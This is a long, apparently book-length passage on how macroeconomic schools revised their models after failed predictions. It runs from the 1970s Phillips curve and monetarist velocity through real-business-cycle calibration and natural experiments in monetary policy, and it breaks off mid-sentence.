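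Lucas and Sargent called the 1970s a "decisive test" of the Keynesian models, though nobody had designed it. They conceded that the models had not determined the decade's erratic policy. But policy had been inflationary on average, so the models implied the lowest unemployment of any decade since the 1940s. Unemployment was instead the highest since the 1930s. They called this "econometric failure on a grand scale" and argued that adding or removing a few variables would not fix it. They also pointed out that forecasters had long corrected their equations by hand, with adjustments called add-factors, because the models kept drifting away from the data.

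Lucas and Sargent did not expect many Keynesians to convert. They wrote that a theoretical framework is always broader and more flexible than any set of equations, so its supporters can hope to find a better set. Robert Solow, who spoke at the same 1978 conference, was unimpressed by their tone. In remarks reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he compared their vocabulary to that of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's combative vice president.

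The 1970s did not provide a decisive test between the schools. Oil prices roughly quadrupled around the end of 1973, and the American government lifted its price controls in 1974. Unemployment averaged 5.6 percent in both 1972 and 1974, but inflation rose from a little over 3 percent to 11 percent. Keynesians attributed much of the increase to oil, food and the end of controls, while monetarists blamed the rapid money growth of 1971 and 1972.

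The Keynesians repaired the Phillips curve by adding expected inflation and supply shocks:

π = πᵉ − *a*(*u* − *u*\*) + *s*,

where *s* is the effect of a supply shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. Hall and Sargent write that the immediate effect of Friedman's address was to make economists add a term that adapts to past inflation. By the late 1970s, almost all the large models assumed that people forecast inflation from its own past values.

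This change added to knowledge because the old equation was wrong and the new one fitted the decade better. But Friedman and Phelps had made the prediction first, so by Lakatos's standard they deserve the credit.

Suppose that in 1974 people expected inflation to stay at the previous year's 6.2 percent, and that unemployment was close to its natural rate. Without the supply shock term, *s*, the equation predicts inflation of about 6 percent. Actual inflation was 11 percent, so *s* has to be about 5. If economists set *s* equal to the error, the equation can never fail, and the new term is a rescue. Robert Gordon and other Keynesians instead tied it to measured prices of food, energy and imports. This version predicts that inflation will drop when oil gets cheaper, even if unemployment does not rise. In 1986 oil prices fell by about half, American inflation dropped from 3.6 to 1.9 percent,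 and unemployment fell slightly. Friedman, the Keynesians' main rival, had argued in 1975 that more expensive oil should have little effect on the average price level, because people who spend more on oil have less to spend on everything else. The Keynesians were right on this point, and Friedman had not shared their prediction.

They had less justification for some of their changes to *u*\*. Many economists put the natural rate at around 4 percent in the early 1960s, but by about 1980 estimates of 6 percent were common. Part of the increase had an independent explanation, because more workers were young and young people change jobs often. But an economist who raises the estimate only because inflation was higher than expected has not explained the inflation. Monetarists could revise their estimates in the same way, since the natural rate was Friedman's idea.

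The repaired equation did not satisfy the new classical economists. *Lucas and Sargent Revisited* (Cochrane, 2014) discusses Simon Wren-Lewis's question of whether Lucas and Sargent objected to an empirical failure or to a method. The repair addressed the failed forecast but did not change the method. An equation in which people always extrapolate past inflation will fail again if a credible central bank gives them a reason to stop doing so.

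James Forder challenges the whole story of a Keynesian defeat. In his 2014 book, *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth*, he argued that economists commonly discussed the effect of expected inflation on wages well before 1968, and that few recommended inflation as a way to reduce unemployment. Lucas and Sargent wrote that "many economists" had urged such a policy, but they named none. Samuelson and Solow had warned in 1960 that the Phillips curve might shift as expectations changed.

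If Forder is right, Keynesians gave up less in the 1970s than the usual account suggests, and adding expectations brought their equations closer to what many of them already thought. That would make the revision look less like an excuse, but the models' forecast of 4 percent unemployment with 4 percent inflation was still wrong, however few economists relied on it.

### Money targets and velocity

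Monetarists had a forecasting failure of their own in the 1980s. Their starting point was an equation for growth rates:

money growth + velocity growth = inflation + real growth.

Velocity is how many times a year the average dollar is spent on goods and services. Statisticians calculate it by dividing total spending on output by the stock of money, so the equation linking the three is true by definition. Using it to forecast inflation requires the auxiliary assumption that velocity is predictable. This seemed reasonable in the United States, where the velocity of M1, which consists mainly of cash and checking accounts, had grown by about 3 percent a year for three decades.

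In October 1979 the Federal Reserve began to base its policy much more closely on money growth. In March 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain published four years of declining targets for sterling M3, a broad measure of money that includes savings deposits. Inflation fell sharply in both countries, along with output and employment, but money did not grow as planned. Britain's target for the first year was 7 to 11 percent, but sterling M3 grew by well over 15 percent. British inflation still fell from 18 percent in 1980 to under 5 percent in 1983, although a monetarist who trusted this measure would have expected it to stay high.

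In the United States, M1 velocity stopped rising and began to fall in 1982. If money grows by 8 percent and real output by 3 percent, a forecaster who expects velocity to grow by 3 percent predicts inflation of 8 + 3 − 3 = 8 percent. If velocity falls by 1 percent instead, inflation is 8 − 1 − 3 = 4 percent.

M1 had been growing fast since mid-1982, and in September 1983 Milton Friedman warned in the *Wall Street Journal* that inflation was likely to surge the following year. Consumer prices rose by only about 4 percent in 1984. He repeated the warning as money growth stayed high, but inflation had fallen below 2 percent by 1986. Cheaper oil explains part of the later error, but not the one in 1984.

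The fixed rule for money growth depended on the same assumption. A central bank that wanted stable prices and expected both velocity and output to grow by 3 percent a year would have kept the money stock constant. With velocity falling by 1 percent a year, total spending would have shrunk at the same rate. Output could have grown by 3 percent a year only if prices fell by 4 percent a year, and a recession would have been more likely.

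Monetarists had sensible explanations for the break. From 1981, banks nationwide could pay interest on checking accounts, so people began to keep savings in them, and these savings counted as M1. Lower inflation and interest rates also made it cheaper to hold money. Friedman's theory had always allowed interest rates to affect how much money people want to hold, so his supporters could keep the theory and drop the assumption of a steady trend. But a central bank can't follow a simple rule for money growth if it first has to predict banking regulation and interest rates.

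Friedman and others also complained that the Federal Reserve had never really tried monetarism, because it had let money growth swing widely from quarter to quarter. The complaint was accurate and is a fair defense of the steady-growth rule, but it does not excuse the inflation forecasts, which were based on actual money growth.

One repair was scientifically respectable because it made a new prediction, although the prediction eventually failed. Many monetarists switched from M1 to M2, which includes savings accounts and whose velocity had shown little trend since the 1950s. They expected M2 to be steadier because money that moves from a savings account to a checking account stays within M2. The relation held up fairly well through the 1980s. In the early 1990s, however, people moved large sums out of bank deposits and into stock and bond funds, and M2 velocity rose unexpectedly. The Federal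 Reserve played down M2 as a guide to policy in 1993.

Economists had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Around 1974, the standard equations for US money demand began to predict that people would hold far more money than they did. Chatelain and Ralf point out that evidence of unstable velocity did not stop monetarism in the 1970s and 1980s. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. His point resembles the Lucas critique and fits the British experience well.

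Most of what economists learned from this failure counted against the school's main policy proposal, a fixed rate of money growth. Friedman told the *Financial Times* in 2003 that money targets had not been a success and that he was no longer sure he would push them as hard as he once had. Most economists still accept his broader claim that central banks are responsible for inflation over the long run, but they no longer think that fixing money growth is the way to control it.

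### Indexation and markup shocks

The first New Keynesian models wrongly predicted how quickly inflation changes. In these models, a firm that gets the chance to change its price considers its future costs, not past inflation, because it may be stuck with the new price for some time. Inflation can therefore drop as soon as people learn that the central bank will be stricter, but actual inflation in the United States has usually moved slowly.

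Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans repaired the model in 2005 with an assumption called indexation. A firm that can't choose a new price still raises its old one by the previous quarter's inflation rate. If prices in general rose by 2 percent last quarter, a firm charging $10 will charge $10.20. Leaving out discounting, the model's Phillips curve becomes

π(t) = ½π(t−1) + ½[expected π(t+1)] + the effect of firms' costs.

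Past inflation now directly affects current inflation, so the model produces slow-moving inflation like that in the data. Smets and Wouters used a milder version, in which firms only partly follow past inflation.

Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan (2009), in *New Keynesian Models*, argued that indexation contradicts what economists know about individual prices. The working-paper version compares the price of a package of toilet paper at a Chicago grocery store with the price that indexation implies, and finds no resemblance. With even partial indexation, every price changes every quarter as long as there is any inflation. But one study of American prices had found that the average price lasts about four months, and another had found about eleven, so this new implication of the repair was false.

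Indexation can be defended as a convenient stand-in for something else, such as firms being slow to notice news. If that is right, indexation could change when monetary policy does, and the model would then be a poor guide to new policies.

Chari and colleagues preferred an explanation from Timothy Cogley and Argia Sbordone, who had kept the New Keynesian account of sticky prices but let the central bank's inflation goal drift over time. If the goal moves slowly, so does inflation, and the model can do without the assumption that firms index their prices. Persistent changes in policy also help to explain why short-term and long-term interest rates have tended to rise and fall together since the Second World War. That pattern suggests that investors expect changes in the short rate to last. In the standard model the short rate always returns to a fixed average, so long rates should move much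 less than they do. The drifting goal is closer to what Lakatos wanted from a revision, because it helps to explain a fact other than the one that prompted it.

The markup shocks in the Smets-Wouters model are harder to defend. They represent sudden changes in how far firms set prices above their costs, and in how far workers' wages exceed the least they would accept. Chari and colleagues calculated how much each shock contributed to the variance of the model's errors in forecasting inflation ten quarters ahead. Price markup shocks contributed 34 percent and wage markup shocks 51 percent, while monetary policy shocks contributed only 5 percent. Most of the model's account of inflation therefore comes from changes it does not explain. The markup shocks resemble the supply shock *s* when an economist sets *s* equal to the error.

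Chari and colleagues also took the wage shock literally, as a change in the wage markup. Smets and Wouters had set the average markup at 50 percent, but when Chari and colleagues re-estimated the model to express the shock in the same units, its standard deviation was 2,587 percent. The alternative was to interpret the shock as a change in how much people value free time, but this implied a strange history of the early 1980s. The economy's ideal output would have fallen along with its actual output, so the recessions would have had almost nothing to do with monetary policy, and the Federal Reserve should have been even stricter.

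On this evidence, the markup shocks in the 2007 model mostly served to protect it from failed predictions, but the unemployment data that Galí, Smets and Wouters added in 2011 gave the later version stronger empirical support.

Chari and colleagues, who belong to the rival neoclassical tradition, recommended its rule that a modeler who adds a parameter must also add new evidence about individual households or firms. The rule would have blocked indexation. But the tradition also accepts that a small model will fit most features of the national data badly, which lets its own supporters dismiss failed predictions. The technology shocks in their models raise similar problems.

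### The missing disinflation

According to Equitable Growth's post, the Keynesian models still tracked the economy usefully after minor adjustments in the 1970s, and their next substantial miss came in the years after 2009. American unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009 and stayed above 8 percent for almost three more years. If people expect inflation to match last year's rate, a slump like this should push inflation down year after year.

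Suppose inflation starts at 2 percent, unemployment stays 4 points above its natural rate for three years, and each of those points lowers inflation by a quarter of a point relative to what people expect. The path of inflation then depends on how people form their expectations.

| Year of the slump | Inflation if people expect last year's rate | Inflation if people always expect 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
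| 1 | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 2 | 0 percent | 1 percent |
| 3 | −1 percent | 1 percent |

From 2009 to 2012, American inflation excluding food and energy mostly stayed between 1 and 2 percent, an episode economists called the missing disinflation. Laurence Ball and Sandeep Mazumder showed in 2011 that a Phillips curve fitted to data from 1960 to 2007 predicted deflation that did not occur.

The most popular explanation is that expectations had become anchored. The Federal Reserve had kept inflation low for so long that people expected about 2 percent regardless of the previous year's rate. Economists had reasons to believe this beyond its usefulness in explaining the slump. Professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts had barely moved since the late 1990s. Lucas and Sargent's work in the 1970s also implied that people should pay less attention to last year's inflation once policy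 stops it from persisting.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko disagreed in 2015. They found that households' inflation expectations had risen between 2009 and 2011 as oil prices recovered, and argued that small and medium-sized firms probably think more like households than like professional forecasters. In their view, this rise in expected inflation kept actual inflation up. A third possibility is that unemployment has less effect on inflation than it once did. If the effect in the example is only half as large, inflation after three years is 0.5 percent even when people expect last year's rate to continue. These explanations are hard to tell apart using only data on inflation and unemployment, though surveys of expectations help.

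The New Keynesian models also did better than this simple equation. Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide took a version of the Smets-Wouters model, added disruptions to lending, and estimated it with data ending in 2008. It predicted a deep recession with only a modest fall in inflation, partly because firms in the model expect the central bank to return inflation to its target. This is a success, but the economists chose the model after they knew what had happened. The model also required prices to be stickier than many studies of individual prices suggest.

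The anchoring explanation added to knowledge to the extent that economists measured expectations separately. It also implied that low unemployment would raise inflation only modestly, and inflation stayed near 2 percent when American unemployment fell below 4 percent in 2018 and 2019. However, a weaker effect of unemployment on inflation would have produced much the same result. The inflation of 2021–23 was a harder test for both explanations.

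## How real-business-cycle theorists changed the test

Like the other schools, real-business-cycle theorists revised their models, but they also changed what counted as failure. In the early 1980s they largely replaced statistical tests with a check of whether an artificial economy built from the model behaved roughly like the real one.

In an interview with George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja, published in 2005, Thomas Sargent recalled that Lucas and Prescott were at first keen to test rational-expectations models statistically, because this held their own school to the standard it accused the Keynesians of failing. After about five years, both told him that "those tests were rejecting too many good models." Sargent was relying on his memory of old conversations, but Prescott made a similar argument in print.

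### Building an economy to compare with the real one

Calibration means setting a model's parameters from outside evidence or chosen targets instead of estimating them all from the data to be explained. Kydland and Prescott calibrated their 1982 model of growth and slow construction.

Kydland and Prescott started with the parameters they could set from outside evidence. They took capital's share of income, a little over a third, from the national accounts. They assumed that about 10 percent of capital wears out each year, people discount the future at about 4 percent a year, and a new factory takes four quarters to build. For a few others, such as how much past work makes people want to rest now, the outside evidence was thin, so they looked for values that made the model fit well.

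They then drew random technology shocks, worked out how the model's households and firms would respond, and recorded the resulting quarterly series for output, consumption, investment and hours. After repeating this many times, they compared the average results with American data.

Both sets of data first had to lose their long-run growth. For this they used a procedure from Hodrick and Prescott, in *Postwar U.S. Business Cycles*, which circulated for years before a journal published it in 1997. If y(t) is the logarithm of output and τ(t) is its trend, the procedure chooses the trend that minimizes

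Σ[y(t) − τ(t)]² + 1600 Σ{[τ(t+1) − τ(t)] − [τ(t) − τ(t−1)]}².

The first sum grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows as the trend bends. A number larger than 1600 would give a straighter trend. Economists subtract the trend from the data and treat the remainder as the business cycle. Prescott reported that the main facts hardly changed with other smooth trends. However, Timothy Cogley and James Nason showed in 1995 that the procedure can produce an apparent business cycle from data that contain none.

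The last step was to compare the model's standard deviations and correlations with those in American data. Kydland and Prescott had set the overall size of the technology shocks so that the model's output would vary as much as American output, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percent. That match is therefore no evidence for the model, and neither is its agreement with the long-run averages they used to choose parameters. The model deserves more credit for making investment much more volatile than consumption, as it is in the data. It did poorly on hours worked, which had a standard deviation of about 2 percent in the United States but only about 1 percent in the model.

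By 1986 Prescott was taking the size of the shocks from measured changes in technology instead. This was an improvement, because the model's prediction of output volatility could now be wrong. But it made the result depend on how well economists could measure technology.

### The case against ordinary tests

Prescott wrote that real-business-cycle models are highly abstract and so "necessarily false, and statistical hypothesis testing will reject them," but he thought economists could still learn from them.

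He had a point. Suppose a model implies that output and hours have a correlation of 0.90, and the true figure is 0.88. For most purposes this is an excellent result. But a standard test will reject the model about half the time with about 500 independent observations, and almost always with several thousand. The test checks whether the model is exactly right, which nobody believed.

But ordinary estimation can also show where a model is badly wrong. In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence*, Sumru Altug (1985) estimated a model very similar to Kydland and Prescott's by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Her results conflicted with theirs. The model left much of the variation in investment in both structures and equipment unexplained, and it could produce much of the variation in hours without the assumption that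 past leisure affects how much people enjoy leisure now. Because investment is the model's central subject, its builders could not blame these failures on an overly strict test of some trivial detail.

Calibrators generally didn't replace the old threshold with a looser one, though they could have, for example by stating beforehand how far the model's hours could differ from actual hours. A reader who learned that hours varied twice as much in the data as in the model therefore had to decide alone whether this was a promising start or a refutation.

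### What the Solow residual measures

Economists can't observe technology directly, so Prescott used the Solow residual, named after Robert Solow. It is the part of output growth that the growth of capital and labor does not account for:

technology growth = output growth − *α* × capital growth − (1 − *α*) × hours growth,

where *α* is capital's share of income. The formula assumes that firms face competition, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that statisticians can measure how much capital and labor firms actually use.

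The last assumption can distort the residual in a recession. Suppose output and hours both fall by 2 percent, the capital stock grows by 1 percent and capital's share is one third. The residual then falls by 1 percent, which looks like a fall in technology. But if firms also leave some machines idle, cutting their use of the capital stock by 3 percent, the capital in use falls by 2 percent and the corrected residual doesn't change.

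| | Counting all capital | Counting only capital in use |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output | −2 percent | −2 percent |
| Part due to hours (two thirds of −2) | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Part due to capital (one third of +1, or of −2) | +0.33 | −0.67 |
| Technology, the remainder | −1 percent | 0 |

Suppose a fall in demand starts a recession and leaves machines idle. An economist who overlooks the idle machines will record a negative technology shock, and a real-business-cycle model fed that shock will produce a recession at about the right time. In 1999, King and Rebelo did a more elaborate version of this exercise, feeding a model the shocks implied by the actual residual. Galí and Rabanal (2004), in *Technology Shocks and Aggregate Fluctuations*, agree that the model's output and hours tracked the historical series surprisingly well. This is a harder test than matching a few variances, but it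 can't rule out that demand moved the residual.

Labor has the same problem. Firms often keep workers in a slump because hiring and training replacements is expensive, a practice called labor hoarding. Jon Fay and James Medoff (1985) surveyed American manufacturers and found that in its latest trough, the typical plant paid for about 4 percent more blue-collar hours than it had useful work for. If the whole economy were like that, the residual would understate technology by two thirds of 4 percent, or 2.7 percent. Other industries may hoard less, but an error of 2.7 percent is large compared with the typical fall in the residual.

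Robert Gordon's *Are Procyclical Productivity Fluctuations a Figment of Measurement Error?* points out that other theorists used the same residual as evidence for their own theories. The residual rises in booms and falls in recessions in most countries. Robert Hall took this as a sign that firms have market power or become more efficient as they produce more, and some theorists argued that trade becomes easier when markets are busy. Economists can't determine which of these accounts is right from the residual alone, so this is another identification problem.

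If the residual measures technology, changes in monetary policy should not predict it. In 1992 Charles Evans found that money, interest rates and government spending all predicted it, and he attributed between a quarter and a half of its variation to changes in demand. A year later Craig Burnside, Martin Eichenbaum and Sergio Rebelo built labor hoarding into a real-business-cycle model and estimated that the variance of technology shocks was about half what standard models assumed.

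### Summers against Prescott

Lawrence Summers had raised several of these objections in 1986 in *Some Skeptical Observations on Real Business Cycle Theory*. He complained that the theories denied things that many academics, and everyone who forecast or managed the economy, considered self-evident. He questioned the model's parameters, asked what the technology shocks were, and argued that labor hoarding better explained why productivity falls in recessions. He also warned that a theory can mimic a set of facts without being anywhere near the truth, a direct objection to judging a model by how well its simulations resemble the data.

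In *Response to a Skeptic*, published in the same issue of the Minneapolis Fed's journal, Prescott (1986) argued that Summers was wrong to look for one identifiable shock behind each recession, because the model produces cycles from small shocks that arrive every quarter. This is mathematically correct. Suppose a typical shock changes technology by 0.7 percent and 95 percent of its effect carries over to the next quarter. Three bad quarters in a row will then leave technology about 2 percent below trend without any event big enough to make the news.

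The reply also makes the claim harder to check, since nobody can look for thousands of small setbacks. Romer complains that there is no evidence from individual firms for negative technology shocks and no sensible account of what one would be. He calls the residual "phlogiston," after the substance that chemists once thought burning released. He also repeats a story from an unnamed economist who asked Prescott at a student's oral examination what the technology shocks were. After an awkward pause, Prescott reportedly growled that they were the traffic outside the window. The story is hostile and secondhand, so it is weak evidence, and worse traffic would in fact reduce what a delivery firm could produce with the same trucks and drivers.

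On other matters, Prescott claimed less than his critics sometimes suggest. He did not say that technology caused the Great Depression or that disruptions to payments and credit were harmless.

Prescott was less convincing on unemployment. Solow had doubted that a model in which markets always clear could explain why people without jobs would gladly change places with similar people who have them. Prescott answered that Richard Rogerson and Gary Hansen had solved the problem with employment lotteries, in which people agree in advance to let chance decide who works. In the simplest version of Hansen's model, everyone is fully insured and consumes the same amount. Those without work also have more free time, so they are better off and wouldn't want to change places with those who have jobs.

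Summers also raised the equity premium, the extra return that investors earn on shares compared with safe assets. Rajnish Mehra and Prescott had shown in 1985 that it averaged about 6 percentage points a year in the United States, while a standard model could explain at most 0.35 of a point. Prescott replied that "this is not a failure of the representative agent construct; it is a success." He thought the theory had been useful for predicting how large a premium people should demand for bearing risk, and that the model suited some questions better than others. Economists learned a lot from that gap. But if a close match to the business cycle and a miss by a factor of 17 on the equity premium both count as successes, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the theory.

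Prescott's opening argument also shifted the burden of proof to Summers. Prescott said Summers had conceded that theory was ahead of measurement, because he had criticized the measurements without supplying better ones that contradicted the theory. But a critic who shows that a measurement is unreliable has reason to doubt it, even without a better one.

### The 75 percent estimate

In the same reply, Prescott gave the best-known number in this dispute. He claimed that technology shocks accounted for more than half of postwar fluctuations, "with a best point estimate near 75 percent." The calculation compares how much output varies in a model with only technology shocks with how much it varies in the data. The result is a share of actual fluctuations only if the model and its shocks are right.

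The share of output variance that technology explains also depends on assumptions about work. In 1985 Hansen ran two versions of a real-business-cycle model with the same technology shocks. When people could choose any number of hours, output had a standard deviation of 1.35 percent. When they had to work a full shift or not at all, it was 1.76 percent, which matched the United States because Hansen had chosen the size of the shocks to make it match. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, technology explains 59 percent of the variance of US output in the first version and 100 percent in the second.

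Summaries of these results can mislead for the same reason. Hansen and Prescott (1993) cite a later estimate that the American economy would have been 70 percent as volatile if technology shocks had been the only shocks. If that figure refers to standard deviations, technology accounts for only 49 percent of the variance.

Eichenbaum examined the precision of such figures in 1991 and found that, after allowing for uncertainty about the model's parameters, the data were compatible with a share anywhere from 5 to 200 percent. The share can exceed 100 percent because the model may fluctuate more than the actual economy. In the same year, Robert King, Charles Plosser, James Stock and Mark Watson used a different statistical method and found that permanent productivity shocks typically explained less than half of the cycle once the analysis included money, prices and interest rates. King and Plosser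 had helped to found real-business-cycle theory, so they had no obvious reason to want a low number.

In "Shocks" (1994), John Cochrane concluded that none of the main candidates (technology, money, oil prices and credit) explained the bulk of economic fluctuations. This counts against both Prescott's 75 percent and the monetarists' explanation. Cochrane suggested that fluctuations might come from news that consumers see and economists don't, in which case economists might never identify the causes. Aiyagari, who, like Prescott, worked at the Minneapolis Fed, objected to this way of measuring technology's contribution, whether the answer was large or small, because there was no corroborating evidence for it.

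### Do people work less when technology improves?

The economist Jordi Galí proposed a more direct test in 1999. In a standard real-business-cycle model, people work more when technology improves, but in a model with sticky prices they may work less at first. If technology lets workers produce 1 percent more per hour but customers don't yet buy more, firms need about 1 percent fewer hours.

Galí assumed that only technology can permanently change output per hour. Instead of the Solow residual, he used a vector autoregression, the kind of forecasting system Sims had recommended, to separate permanent shocks to productivity from temporary ones. A burst of government spending might raise output per hour for a year by making firms use their machines harder, but under Galí's assumption the effect has to fade.

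Galí found that hours worked fell after technology improved. He and Rabanal repeated the exercise with American data from 1948 to 2002. Hours dropped immediately and took more than a year to recover, while output rose only a little at first. Hours did not rise on impact in any of the 500 simulated samples they drew to gauge the uncertainty. Technology shocks explained just 7 percent of the variance of output over the business cycle and 5 percent of the variance of hours.

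The way output and hours move together was also evidence against the standard model. Their correlation over the American business cycle is 0.88. Galí and Rabanal found a correlation of −0.08 in the movements they attributed to technology and 0.96 in the rest, so technology shocks did not produce anything like a normal boom or recession.

Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball reached a similar result by another route. They tried to correct the Solow residual, industry by industry, for market power, returns to scale and changes in how hard firms use their workers and machines. Nobody records effort, so they inferred it from hours per worker, assuming that a firm that needs more from its staff will ask for both longer hours and harder work. When their corrected measure of technology improved, firms sharply cut their use of labor and other inputs. Output hardly changed at first, then settled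 at a higher level after several years.

Michael Kiley's results for individual industries agree with this. He applied Galí's method to 17 manufacturing industries and found that technology shocks moved employment and productivity in opposite directions in 15 of them.

Supporters of real-business-cycle models replied that Galí's method misleads. In a 2005 working paper, Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan generated artificial data from a real-business-cycle model in which hours rise when technology improves. When they applied the method to these data, they wrongly found that hours fell. The method can't refute the theory if it would reject it even when it is true. The error arises because an economist with a few decades of data has to infer permanent effects from a small number of past quarters, and capital in the model builds up so slowly that those quarters leave out much of what matters.

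Economists also disagreed about how to handle hours. Galí's preferred version used the change in hours from one quarter to the next, which is appropriate if hours can drift permanently. His statistical tests supported this choice. Lawrence Christiano, Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson objected that hours per person can't drift forever, because a day has only 24 hours. When they used the level of hours instead, hours rose after a technology shock. In 2004, they reported that hours also rose when they used the technology measure of Basu, Fernald and Kimball.

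Fernald answered in 2007 that the level version was picking up slow changes in the trend. American productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s and sped up again in the mid-1990s, and hours per person happened to be high when growth was fast and lower in between. Once he allowed for these breaks, hours fell in both versions.

The evidence that hours initially fall when technology improves seems stronger to a neutral reader, because Galí's method and the cleaned residual have different weaknesses. But a fall in hours would not show that prices are sticky. Neville Francis and Valerie Ramey found that hours can also fall in a model with flexible prices if people change their spending habits slowly and firms find it expensive to change their investment plans. A real-business-cycle theorist could therefore accept Galí's result, add these features to the model and still believe that money hardly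 matters.

### What the new standard gave its supporters

A school that sets its own standard of success can choose which facts its models have to match. Kydland and Prescott's model had to match variances and correlations, but it did not have to identify particular shocks, forecast the next recession or pass a likelihood test. Each omission was defensible, but together they allowed the model to count as a success while critics pointed to large failures in hours, investment and share returns. In "Theory Ahead of Business Cycle Measurement," Prescott suggested that much of the main remaining mismatch, involving labor and output, might disappear if economists measured their variables more consistently with the theory. He could have been right, but a theory is harder to refute if its supporters can blame the data whenever the two disagree.

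Calibration also had merits. Economists had to build a complete artificial economy and report how large its fluctuations were, instead of arguing only about whether an effect was positive or negative. Because they relied on outside evidence, they could not choose every parameter to fit the data, though Lars Hansen and James Heckman warned in 1996 that an estimate from a study of individual workers may not mean the same thing in a model of the whole economy. Simulation also helped economists check statistical methods, as Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan's reply to Galí shows.

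Calibration could also reveal failures that mattered. In a model with only technology shocks, hours and productivity rise and fall almost in step, but in American data they are only weakly related. Christiano and Eichenbaum (1992) called this a dramatic failure of existing real-business-cycle models. They added changes in government spending, which can make people work more without making them more productive, and this brought the model closer to the data. They then formally tested the model on only this relation and a few others, allowing for sampling error. Such a test answers Prescott's complaint that statistical tests will reject any simplified model, but a model can still fail it.

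## What natural experiments have and have not settled

Comparing a model's correlations with those in the data can show that the model is wrong, but not what would happen if a central bank or government changed its policy. To find that out directly, economists would have to change policy at random, which no central bank will let them do. They look instead for natural experiments, which are events that change a policy for reasons unrelated to the outcome economists want to study.

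### Why policy is rarely random

Natural experiments are rare because policymakers usually act in response to the economy. Nakamura and Steinsson (2017) point out in *Identification in Macroeconomics* that the Federal Reserve employs hundreds of economists so that its decisions respond to every piece of news. It cut interest rates sharply in 2008 because house prices were falling and banks were in trouble. Someone who compared only interest rates and output that year would conclude that lower rates cause recessions.

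Suppose a stimulus worth 1 percent of spending raises output by 1 percent. If the central bank fully offsets every change in private demand, output never moves and policy appears to do nothing. If it offsets only half of each change, a 4 percent fall in private demand leads to a 2 percent stimulus and a 2 percent fall in output. A regression of output on policy then gives an effect of −1, when the true effect is +1.

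Controlling for other variables helps less than one might expect. Many economists use a vector autoregression and treat as random any interest-rate change that its variables don't predict. On September 17, 2001, the Federal Reserve cut its target rate from 3.5 to 3 percent because of the terrorist attacks six days earlier. The attacks had not yet affected the figures for production and prices, so a standard vector autoregression shows a random cut of 0.48 percentage points that month. It then attributes any unusual economic weakness in the following months to the cut.

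Nakamura and Steinsson asked prominent macroeconomists for the most convincing evidence that monetary policy affects the real economy. The most common answers were Friedman and Schwartz's history, the disinflation under Paul Volcker and Michael Mussa's study of exchange rates. Vector autoregressions were not among them, although they had dominated published research for years.

### Friedman and Schwartz's "crucial experiments"

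In *A Monetary History*, Friedman and Schwartz singled out three occasions when the Federal Reserve tightened policy sharply even though economic conditions did not force it to. They compared these with "the crucial experiments of the physical scientist."

In the first half of 1920, the Federal Reserve raised its discount rate, the interest rate it charges banks, from 4.75 to 7 percent although a downturn was already beginning. In October 1931, in the middle of the Depression, it raised the rate from 1.5 to 3.5 percent when Britain had just left the gold standard and investors were pulling gold out of the United States. In 1936 and early 1937, it announced that it would double the reserves banks had to hold. Output fell after all three decisions. After the last, industrial production dropped 33 percent between May 1937 and May 1938.

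In *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* (1989), Romer and Romer found possible causes other than monetary policy in each case. Government purchases fell by 13 percentage points of national output between 1918 and 1921. Several other countries, including Britain and Canada, had deeper slumps than the United States, which suggests that American monetary policy was not the only cause. Industrial production had already been falling for two years before the 1931 rate increase, at about the same pace as afterward, so it is hard to say how much of the later fall the increase caused.

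The recession of 1937 was the most promising case because output had been growing quickly beforehand. But the federal budget also tightened by 2.4 percent of national output that year, because a veterans' bonus ended and the government began collecting social security taxes widely. Keynesians had long cited the recession as evidence for the power of fiscal policy. Friedman and Schwartz's explanation also depends on banks having cut lending to rebuild their spare reserves. But Romer and Romer found no visible change in the ratio of reserves to deposits until December 1937, when most of the fall in production was over.

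They also suspected that Friedman and Schwartz had unintentionally looked harder for monetary mistakes before slumps than before booms. In early 1933 the Federal Reserve raised the discount rate during a banking panic, and President Roosevelt then closed every bank in the country. In 1941 the Federal Reserve raised reserve requirements by as much as it had in each of the last two increases of 1936–37. Output grew after both episodes, and neither appears on Friedman and Schwartz's list.

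Countries' departures from the gold standard provide better evidence from the same period. American industrial production rose sharply after Roosevelt left gold in April 1933, but he changed many other policies at the same time. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs compared countries and found that those that left gold earlier recovered earlier. Roosevelt's other policies can't explain that pattern, although a country's decision to leave may have depended on its economic condition.

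### The Romers' dates

Romer and Romer tried to avoid this selection problem by applying a narrow rule to the Federal Reserve's postwar records. They counted a shock only when officials decided that existing inflation was too high and acted to reduce it, accepting that output might fall. They included October 1947, partly because a staff economist had said that year that there "would and should be a mild recession," but excluded the 1966 credit squeeze because officials were trying to prevent a boom.

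The rule produced six dates between 1947 and 1979. Romer and Romer found that the shift to anti-inflationary policy raised unemployment by an average of two percentage points. They later added December 1988 to the list.

Kevin Hoover and Stephen Perez objected in 1994 that the Romers' seven dates lie suspiciously close to jumps in oil prices. Five are within three months of a jump, and all seven are within nine. Given thirteen oil shocks over more than four decades, chance alone would probably put only one or two of the dates within three months. An obvious explanation for the overlap is that expensive oil raises inflation, and the Romers were looking for moments when inflation worried the Federal Reserve. If expensive oil also causes recessions, it may have caused some of the unemployment they attributed to monetary policy.

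*Narrative and VAR approaches to monetary policy* (Leeper, 1997) argued that the Romers' approach has the same identification problems as vector autoregressions. Leeper found that earlier economic data could predict the Romers' dates, which suggests that policy was responding to the economy after all. The Romers repeated his analysis seven times, leaving out one date each time. The equations never predicted the missing date, so they had probably fitted coincidences in a short list of dates.

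Romer and Romer (2023), in *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, returned to the question with fuller records, reading roughly 50 to 100 pages for each policy meeting from 1946 to 2016. They kept all the old shocks, moving one by a month, and added tightenings in September 1958 and May 1981 and a loosening in January 1972. To measure the effects, they estimated

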